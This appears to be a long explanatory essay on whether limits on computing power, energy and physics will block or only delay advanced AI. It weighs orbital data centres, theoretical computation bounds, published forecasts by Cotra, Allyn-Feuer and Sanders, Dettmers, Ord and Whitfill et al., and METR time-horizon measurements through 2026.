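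Several companies have started working on computing in orbit. Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites carrying its own AI chips, with two test satellites due in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Nachtrieb and Smith note that one of its main stated reasons was to move towards a civilisation that uses its star's whole output. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, a million would supply 100 GW, about 3 percent of world electricity. That would be a large addition to AI computing but a tiny fraction of the sun's output.

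Cooling computers is harder in space than on Earth, although companies often describe it as free. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates at most 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a gigawatt of computers needs more than a square kilometre of radiators. The same computers need about three square kilometres of solar panels, so the radiators would be smaller than the panels. Radiators don't make orbital computing impossible, but they add to what companies have to launch.

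Launch is the largest extra cost of putting data centres in orbit. Suppose satellites weigh 20 kilograms for each kilowatt of power, about the same as present communications satellites. A gigawatt of them would weigh 20,000 tonnes. At $3,000 a kilogram, launching them would cost $60 billion, more than Jensen Huang's estimate for a whole gigawatt data centre on the ground. At $200 a kilogram, the launch would cost $4 billion. That is $800 a year for each kilowatt if the satellites last five years, compared with about $880 a year for a kilowatt of electricity on Earth at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Google estimated that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, but this depends on SpaceX's Starship or a similar rocket flying very often.

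Other costs of orbital computing are harder to estimate. Radiation damages chips and memory, broken parts are hard to replace, and satellites need very fast links to work together on one training run. Chips cost far more than electricity, so saving on power doesn't help much if the chips fail sooner. For the next decade or two, orbital computing makes the most sense for companies that can't get enough power on the ground at any price.

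The case for computing in space is stronger over centuries, because heat limits how much computing people can do on the Earth's surface. But capturing the sun's whole output would require collectors surrounding it. At the Earth's distance from the sun, they would have to cover 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. If they weighed one kilogram per square metre, their total mass would be nearly that of the planet Mercury. Collectors closer to the sun could be much smaller, but they would have to withstand more heat.

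### The outermost bounds

Physicists have also asked how large a computer could be if engineers could build anything that physics allows. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considered a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By a result in quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the computer's mass became usable energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit would be:

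2 × 9 × 10^16 / (π × 1.05 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

That is four times what Bremermann's bound allows for a kilogram. These are operations on single bits, and a FLOP takes many of them.

The contents of such a machine would be at about 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compared them to "a thermonuclear explosion". The machine would also make errors, and removing them releases heat. Even if it made only one error in every 10^10 operations, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the sun produces. Lloyd therefore thought a real machine would have to run more slowly. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit in each atomic nucleus might perform about 10^40 operations per second.

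The computers Lloyd considered in 2000 ran at about 10^10 operations per second, 40 orders of magnitude below his limit. If speed kept doubling every two years, as he took Moore's law to mean, computers would reach the limit around 2250. He called it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), estimated a limit on how much any civilisation could compute. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for any signal from them to reach us. This limits the amount of matter within reach. Krauss and Starkman imagined machines travelling outwards at close to the speed of light, turning matter into radiation and beaming it home. The expansion stretches and weakens the radiation on its way, so a civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

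An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, and cooling a computer below it takes energy. Dividing all the energy a civilization could ever collect by the energy needed to process one bit at that temperature gives a bound of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole future. "Universal Limits on Computation" concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. This fits a doubling every 18 months from a single bit, since 400 doublings multiply a number by about 10^120. The 600-year limit is generous, because the world's AI chips already perform roughly 10^30 FLOP a year, and the same growth from there would reach the bound in about 450 years.

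Growth in energy use would have to slow long before reaching that bound. A civilisation occupying a sphere of radius X can use power in proportion to X³, so to keep growing at a rate r it has to expand at a speed of rX/3. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that this speed cannot exceed the speed of light. At 2 percent annual growth, it reaches that limit when X is 150 light years. By their formula, this happens in a little over 2,000 years, after which growth can't stay exponential.

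Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites estimates that computing would reach these limits in 2250 or in 600 years, and concludes that we are too far from the limits for them to have "a meaningful impact" on when AI will match the most skilled people at most mental work. (It attributes the 2250 date to a doubling time of 18 months, which would reach Lloyd's limit around 2200.) This conclusion seems right, but it doesn't rule out a practical limit on AI. That would have to come from heat, power or the efficiency of ordinary chips, which would stop growth long before Lloyd's limit did.

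### How far to trust forecasts over centuries

Estimates of how large computers could become deserve more trust than forecasts of when they will get there, because no invention will make the sun brighter or let a planet lose heat except by radiating it. But *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) notes that engineers have got around some limits in the past, and suggests that their difficulties with new technologies may point to undiscovered limits. The real ceiling could therefore be higher or lower than today's estimates.

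The dates depend on growth rates that nobody can know. A forecast of 2 percent growth a year for 400 years assumes that people will want 3,000 times as much energy, but energy use rose only 30-fold over the last two centuries. Wars, a shrinking population or a decision to leave land alone could stop the growth, while cheap robot labour could speed it up greatly. The forecasts by Schwartz, Moravec, and Lohn and Musser checked earlier covered between a few years and about 30, and some of them were still badly wrong.

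If the world's energy use never rose again, all AI computing worldwide could still reach between 3 × 10^33 and 10^34 FLOP a year in the distant future. This estimate assumes that AI takes the 10 to 30 percent of electricity that Forethought allows, or 350 to 1,050 GW. It also assumes that ordinary chips reach 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for 16-bit arithmetic.

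## Whether a shortage of computing would block AI or delay it

Even with no growth in energy use, the world's AI chips could eventually do at least six million times as much computing in a year as Grok 4's training run took. Whether that would be enough depends on what advanced AI needs. The claim that a shortage of compute will prevent it rests on three premises:

1. Significant AI needs at least R FLOP to train.
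2. No project will have R FLOP available by date T.
3. Better software will not bring the requirement within any project's reach by T.

If all three are true, nobody will train significant AI by T. The same argument applies to running a system if R is a speed. The conclusion covers only the years up to T, so anyone who thinks a shortage of computing will block AI permanently has to defend the premises about projects and software for every future date.

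### Testing the premises

The sceptic's argument works only if R is a minimum, but Carlsmith and Cotra estimated how much computing would be enough. The best evidence for a minimum is that Grok 4, trained with far more computation than a human lifetime contains, still can't do everything an adult can. But this is evidence only about the training methods of 2025. Anyone who sets the minimum far above the lifetime figure is assuming that developers won't find a comparably efficient way of learning before T, which is reasonable for 2030 but much less so for 2100.

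The premise that no project will have enough computing is easiest to defend over a few years, because large data centres take years to build and outsiders can count them. Epoch AI's highest estimate of what chip supply would allow by 2030 was a training run of 5 × 10^30 FLOP, so if training advanced AI with the methods of 2030 takes 10^34 FLOP, nobody will do it by then. Over longer periods the premise depends on a guess about budgets, and Lohn and Musser's guess was too low.

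The premise about software must hold for every method anyone might find before T. Software gains compound, so the premise quickly becomes less plausible as T gets later.

The premises about projects and software are also connected, which helps the sceptic. Researchers test their ideas on computers, so if compute stops growing, software may not keep improving at its old pace.

### How long the hardest case would take

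Cotra's evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is the largest of the standard estimates. It is 2 × 10^14 times Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, a shortfall of 14.3 orders of magnitude. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, closing the shortfall would take:

14.3 / log₁₀(5) = 14.3 / 0.70 ≈ 20 years

At 1.4-fold a year, roughly what better chips alone might provide, it would take 98 years. For comparison, the table includes a middle estimate, Cotra's 3 × 10^34 FLOP for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, which is 7.8 orders of magnitude above the computation used to train Grok 4.

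| Yearly growth | Years to 10^41 FLOP | Years to 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold | 20 | 11 |
| Compute 1.4-fold | 98 | 53 |
| Compute 5-fold, software 3-fold | 12 | 7 |
| Compute 1.4-fold, software 3-fold | 23 | 12 |
| Compute 1.4-fold, software 3-fold until it has gained five orders of magnitude | 64 | 19 |

The last row uses only the better-supported part of Forethought's estimate of the software gains still to come. The table also omits software gains since 2020, although Cotra's requirements assume 2020 methods. Five years of threefold annual gains would reduce those requirements by another 2.4 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 16 years of growth at the 1.4-fold rate.

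None of these growth rates can continue indefinitely, so it also matters whether hardware can grow enough to cover the shortfall. Forethought's ceilings for chips and energy on Earth allow about 11 orders of magnitude of further growth. At that limit, a training run that used the same share of the world's AI computing as Grok 4's would reach about 5 × 10^37 FLOP, 2,000 times too little for the evolution anchor. Software could make up the difference in about seven years if its efficiency tripled each year. Without any software gain, one run would need all the AI chips on Earth for about a year.

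With ordinary circuits, the room for growth shrinks to about seven orders of magnitude, and software improvements would have to provide the other 7.3. That is within Forethought's full estimate of 12 orders but more than the five that are better supported. If energy use also stayed flat and software gained only five orders, meeting the evolution anchor would take 100 to 300 years of all the world's AI computing.

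A shortage of computing could block AI for as far ahead as anyone can plan only if human-level AI takes a search the size of evolution, software gains stop early, and people never build a different kind of chip or collect much more energy. The assumption about evolution seems the least likely, since natural selection was a very inefficient way to search for intelligence.

The middle estimate, by contrast, requires growth of 7.8 orders of magnitude, well within the possible 11. With ordinary chips, the possible growth falls short by only a factor of about six. Even if energy use stayed flat, software gains of five orders of magnitude would cut the requirement to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, at most a ten-thousandth of the computing the world could do in a year. If the middle estimate is right, slow growth in computing would delay advanced AI by decades at most.

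### A forecast of less than 1 percent by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives one of the most detailed arguments that AI will run short of compute by a particular date. Ari Allyn-Feuer works on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, who studied transistor physics for his doctorate, was working at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent.

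The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this transformative AGI, to distinguish it from systems that are very capable but expensive, or that are cheap but good at only some tasks. They listed ten things that all have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

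| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
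| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The two steps about computing, one on running costs and one on chips and power, have a combined probability of about 7 percent. The other eight multiply to 5.4 percent, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at about that level even with unlimited free computing.

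Their lowest probability, 16 percent for running costs, depends heavily on their estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They thought hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by no more than about two within 15 years. An AI system would therefore have to run on about 1,000 times less computing than the brain uses. They gave an 80 percent chance that the requirement lay within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Spreading that 80 percent evenly over the eight orders of magnitude and splitting the rest between the two tails gives a 20 percent chance that the requirement is at least 1,000 times below the brain's, which is close to their 16 percent.

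Two orders of magnitude in 15 years is a fair forecast for hardware, since chips improving 1.4-fold a year would improve about 155-fold. The brain figure is much more doubtful, because it is at Carlsmith's upper limit, far above his main range. Using 10^17, the top of that range, in the same rough calculation raises the chance from 20 percent to about 50 percent. Using his central figure of 10^15 raises it to about 70 percent.

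Present prices lead to the same conclusion. An H100 that sells for $30,000 and uses $3,000 of electricity over five years costs about 75 cents an hour, excluding buildings and cooling. At that rate, $25 an hour pays for 33 of them. Their combined rating is 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 30 times Carlsmith's central figure but only 1/3,000 of the lowest brain figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

They put the chance of producing enough chips and power at 46 percent because the quantity needed is so uncertain. They thought making about 100,000 silicon wafers would be easy and making a billion nearly impossible. This step still matters even if running costs fall below $25 an hour. The work of a billion full-time workers at that price would cost about $50 trillion a year, more than a third of world output. The definition covers nearly all human work, so cheap machines would be enough only if there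 were also a great many of them.

### Whether multiplying the steps is fair

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They considered two ways it could mislead, one of which is that a chain of steps may leave out other routes to the same result. They answered that their steps didn't assume any particular algorithm and were generic, apart from the assumption that AI in 2043 would run on ordinary transistors made in expensive factories.

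A forecaster may also estimate each step by itself and forget that success at one makes success at the next more likely. Suppose four steps all depend on whether human-level AI is easy to build, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is. Each step has a 90 percent chance of success if it is easy and a 30 percent chance if it is not. Any one step has a 48 percent chance overall, and multiplying the four chances together gives 5 percent. But the chance that all four succeed is 20 percent. The chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, rises from 48 percent to 64, 78 and 85 percent, because each success is evidence that the problem is easy.

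Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had allowed for this. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's, and said their 46 percent estimate would otherwise have been substantially lower. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, on the grounds that AGI would frighten governments. Outsiders can't easily check whether they adjusted enough. Their steps measure different things, so the probabilities needn't rise from one row to the next. But success on algorithms, learning speed and running cost plausibly has a common cause, and their estimates for those steps fall from 60 to 40 to 16 percent.

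"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" makes a claim about timing. It accepts that AGI is possible and likely, and it puts substantially higher odds on transformative AGI after 2043.

### Dettmers and Fu on physical limits

Dettmers went further in December 2025, arguing that AGI "will not happen". He believed graphics chips had reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, in his account, designers had made one-time improvements, such as tensor cores, faster memory and shorter number formats. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thought the transformer was close to the best design physics allows, which would leave even a superintelligence little to improve.

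Computing per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, and Ho and colleagues thought conventional chips could still become roughly 200 times as efficient. Both are hard to reconcile with an end to improvement around 2018, even though transistors are shrinking slowly and number formats can't get much shorter.

His rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources also implies that slower growth in compute would slow progress, not stop it. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of compute, a fall in growth from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year would slow progress to about a fifth of its former speed (log 1.4 / log 5 ≈ 0.21). Progress would end only if compute stopped growing and software stopped improving.

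Dettmers himself gave reasons to think software can substitute for hardware. He pointed out that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai had come close to the best models with far fewer resources, and warned that expensive data centres could become a liability. His own work on coding agents, AI systems that write and fix software, is an even clearer example. In 2024 he tested a small open model with 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects, and it solved almost none. The model kept misspelling function names, so he added a program that matched each name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7 percent. Making sure its commands ended properly raised it to 14 percent, and further fixes brought it to 24. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 25 percent with comparable tools at the time.

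These fixes required no new training compute. They helped a small model catch up with a large one on one kind of task, which is a smaller achievement than making a new frontier model. Still, if software can do this much, compute alone probably doesn't set the limit.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice-president at Together AI, answered Dettmers within a week. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of the capacity of their existing hardware. Training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's used only about 20 percent of the chips' rated speed, and running a finished model often used less than 10 percent. He also called current models a "lagging indicator", because developers trained them on older and smaller clusters than the ones now coming into use.

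Perfect use of the chips would make training at most five times faster. That equals the gain from one year of fivefold growth, or from nearly five years of 1.4-fold annual growth. Dettmers could reply that chips sit idle because they are waiting for data, which is his point about physics. The disagreement is therefore about how much of this waiting can be eliminated with better programs.

When the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, they differed less about what AI could already do. Fu said that agents could write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control a chip's arithmetic and are among the hardest to write well. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. In a separate essay that month, he argued that people would still have to direct agents because computing is finite and "agents cannot do everything at once". This is a more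 modest claim about compute, that a shortage could limit how much work AI does long after AI is able to do it.

### The rising price of further gains

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that each further gain from compute takes much more compute than before. He studied reinforcement learning (RL), the phase of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. He began with two charts OpenAI published that show how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

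Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while giving it 100 times as much RL training raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in RL training therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, shows a roughly similar trend, with 10,000 times as much RL compute raising the score from 26 to 88 percent.

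Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pre-training compute by about 100. Earlier work suggested that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times as much thinking. RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same gain, so matching one step would take about a million times as much RL compute.

These increases added little to total compute at first because RL started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL added about 1 percent to the compute used for pre-training, and o3's added about 10 percent. But xAI's presentation of Grok 4 suggested that its RL had used as much compute as pre-training. A tenfold increase in RL from that level makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same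 size and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that RL could not provide even one more gain of that size.

A millionfold shortfall in computing would take nearly nine years to close if computing grew fivefold a year, or 41 years if it grew 1.4-fold a year. Developers could get the same gain by increasing the computing used for pre-training 100-fold, if they can find enough good text.

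Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raised doubts about Ord's numbers. He read the slopes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and OpenAI had removed the values from the horizontal axes. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In one small-scale comparison, a newer algorithm learned more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computing.

Epoch AI also disputed that high running costs would last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimated that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 would cost $500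 two years later. Epoch AI cautioned that very small models may never be good general agents, and that cheap copies of larger models often do better on tests than in practical use.

Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best AI systems was rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the cost of the tasks METR uses to test AI systems and found that cost relative to a human worker had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even when it capped spending at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months.

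By February 2026 Ord was making a milder forecast. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he estimated that compute's contribution to AI progress would roughly halve. He expected progress to slow noticeably from 2027, not 2026, because developers could still increase RL compute about tenfold, and then perhaps tenfold again. He accepted that a new way of using compute might replace the old ones, as happened repeatedly with Moore's law.

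### How much a compute slowdown would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the length of the delay directly. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months for software tasks, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially. Their model has two equations:

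Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F turns effective compute into a task length. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. If horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, F must be a power law, and the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

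They tested the power law on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in almost a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families and tests, or 95 percent after adjusting for how well each model balanced parameters against data. With fixed algorithms, ten times as much compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. But the data covered only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other tests, and the line flattened slightly for the largest models.

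For the forecast, they took OpenAI's own projection of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the rate of 2029–30 would continue. They compared this with a continuation of the old trend:

- AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.
- AI that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

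The delay is longer for more demanding goals because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. For example, if each doubling took 14 months instead of seven, a goal eight doublings away would be delayed by 56 months, and a goal two doublings away by 14 months.

The model assumes that only experiments improve algorithms, which rules out AI research that speeds itself up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is contestable. Adding human researchers to the model changed little: if compute growth halved while staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50. If compute stopped growing, the second equation implies that algorithms would still improve, though ever more slowly, so the model gives a long delay and no fixed ceiling.

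OpenAI's spending roughly tripled in 2026, so the slowdown hasn't started yet.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Measured task lengths have grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend in that model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). It put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR corrected its method in March and cut recent values by up to 20 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

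A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If task length doubled every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2028, or in 2027 if it doubled every four months. Both dates come before 2029, the date Whitfill and colleagues got by extending the old trend, and before most of the slowdown they modelled would take effect.

AI has improved even faster at mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 percent, on an earlier version of the problem set.

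METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks because the suite has too few long ones. The strongest models are therefore at or beyond the test's limit, and its results cannot show whether growth has continued, sped up or slowed since the spring.

A horizon at 50 percent reliability also means the system fails half the time on tasks of that length. Ord had proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a system with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Later work by Gus Hamilton suggests that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. In Tremlett and Ord, Ord noted that Hamilton's estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20. An employer who needs reliable work therefore can't learn much from the 16-hour figure about which jobs AI could take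 over.

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks whose results a program can check, which is the kind of work that reinforcement learning trains best. Ord thought this had made scores on such tests less representative of other abilities. A model might do two days of programming and still handle a long negotiation badly or fail to choose a worthwhile research question. The scores also don't measure physical work, which Dettmers counts as part of AGI. If AI systems remain weak in these areas, we can't tell from the measurements whether they need 100 times more compute, a better training method or data that nobody has collected.
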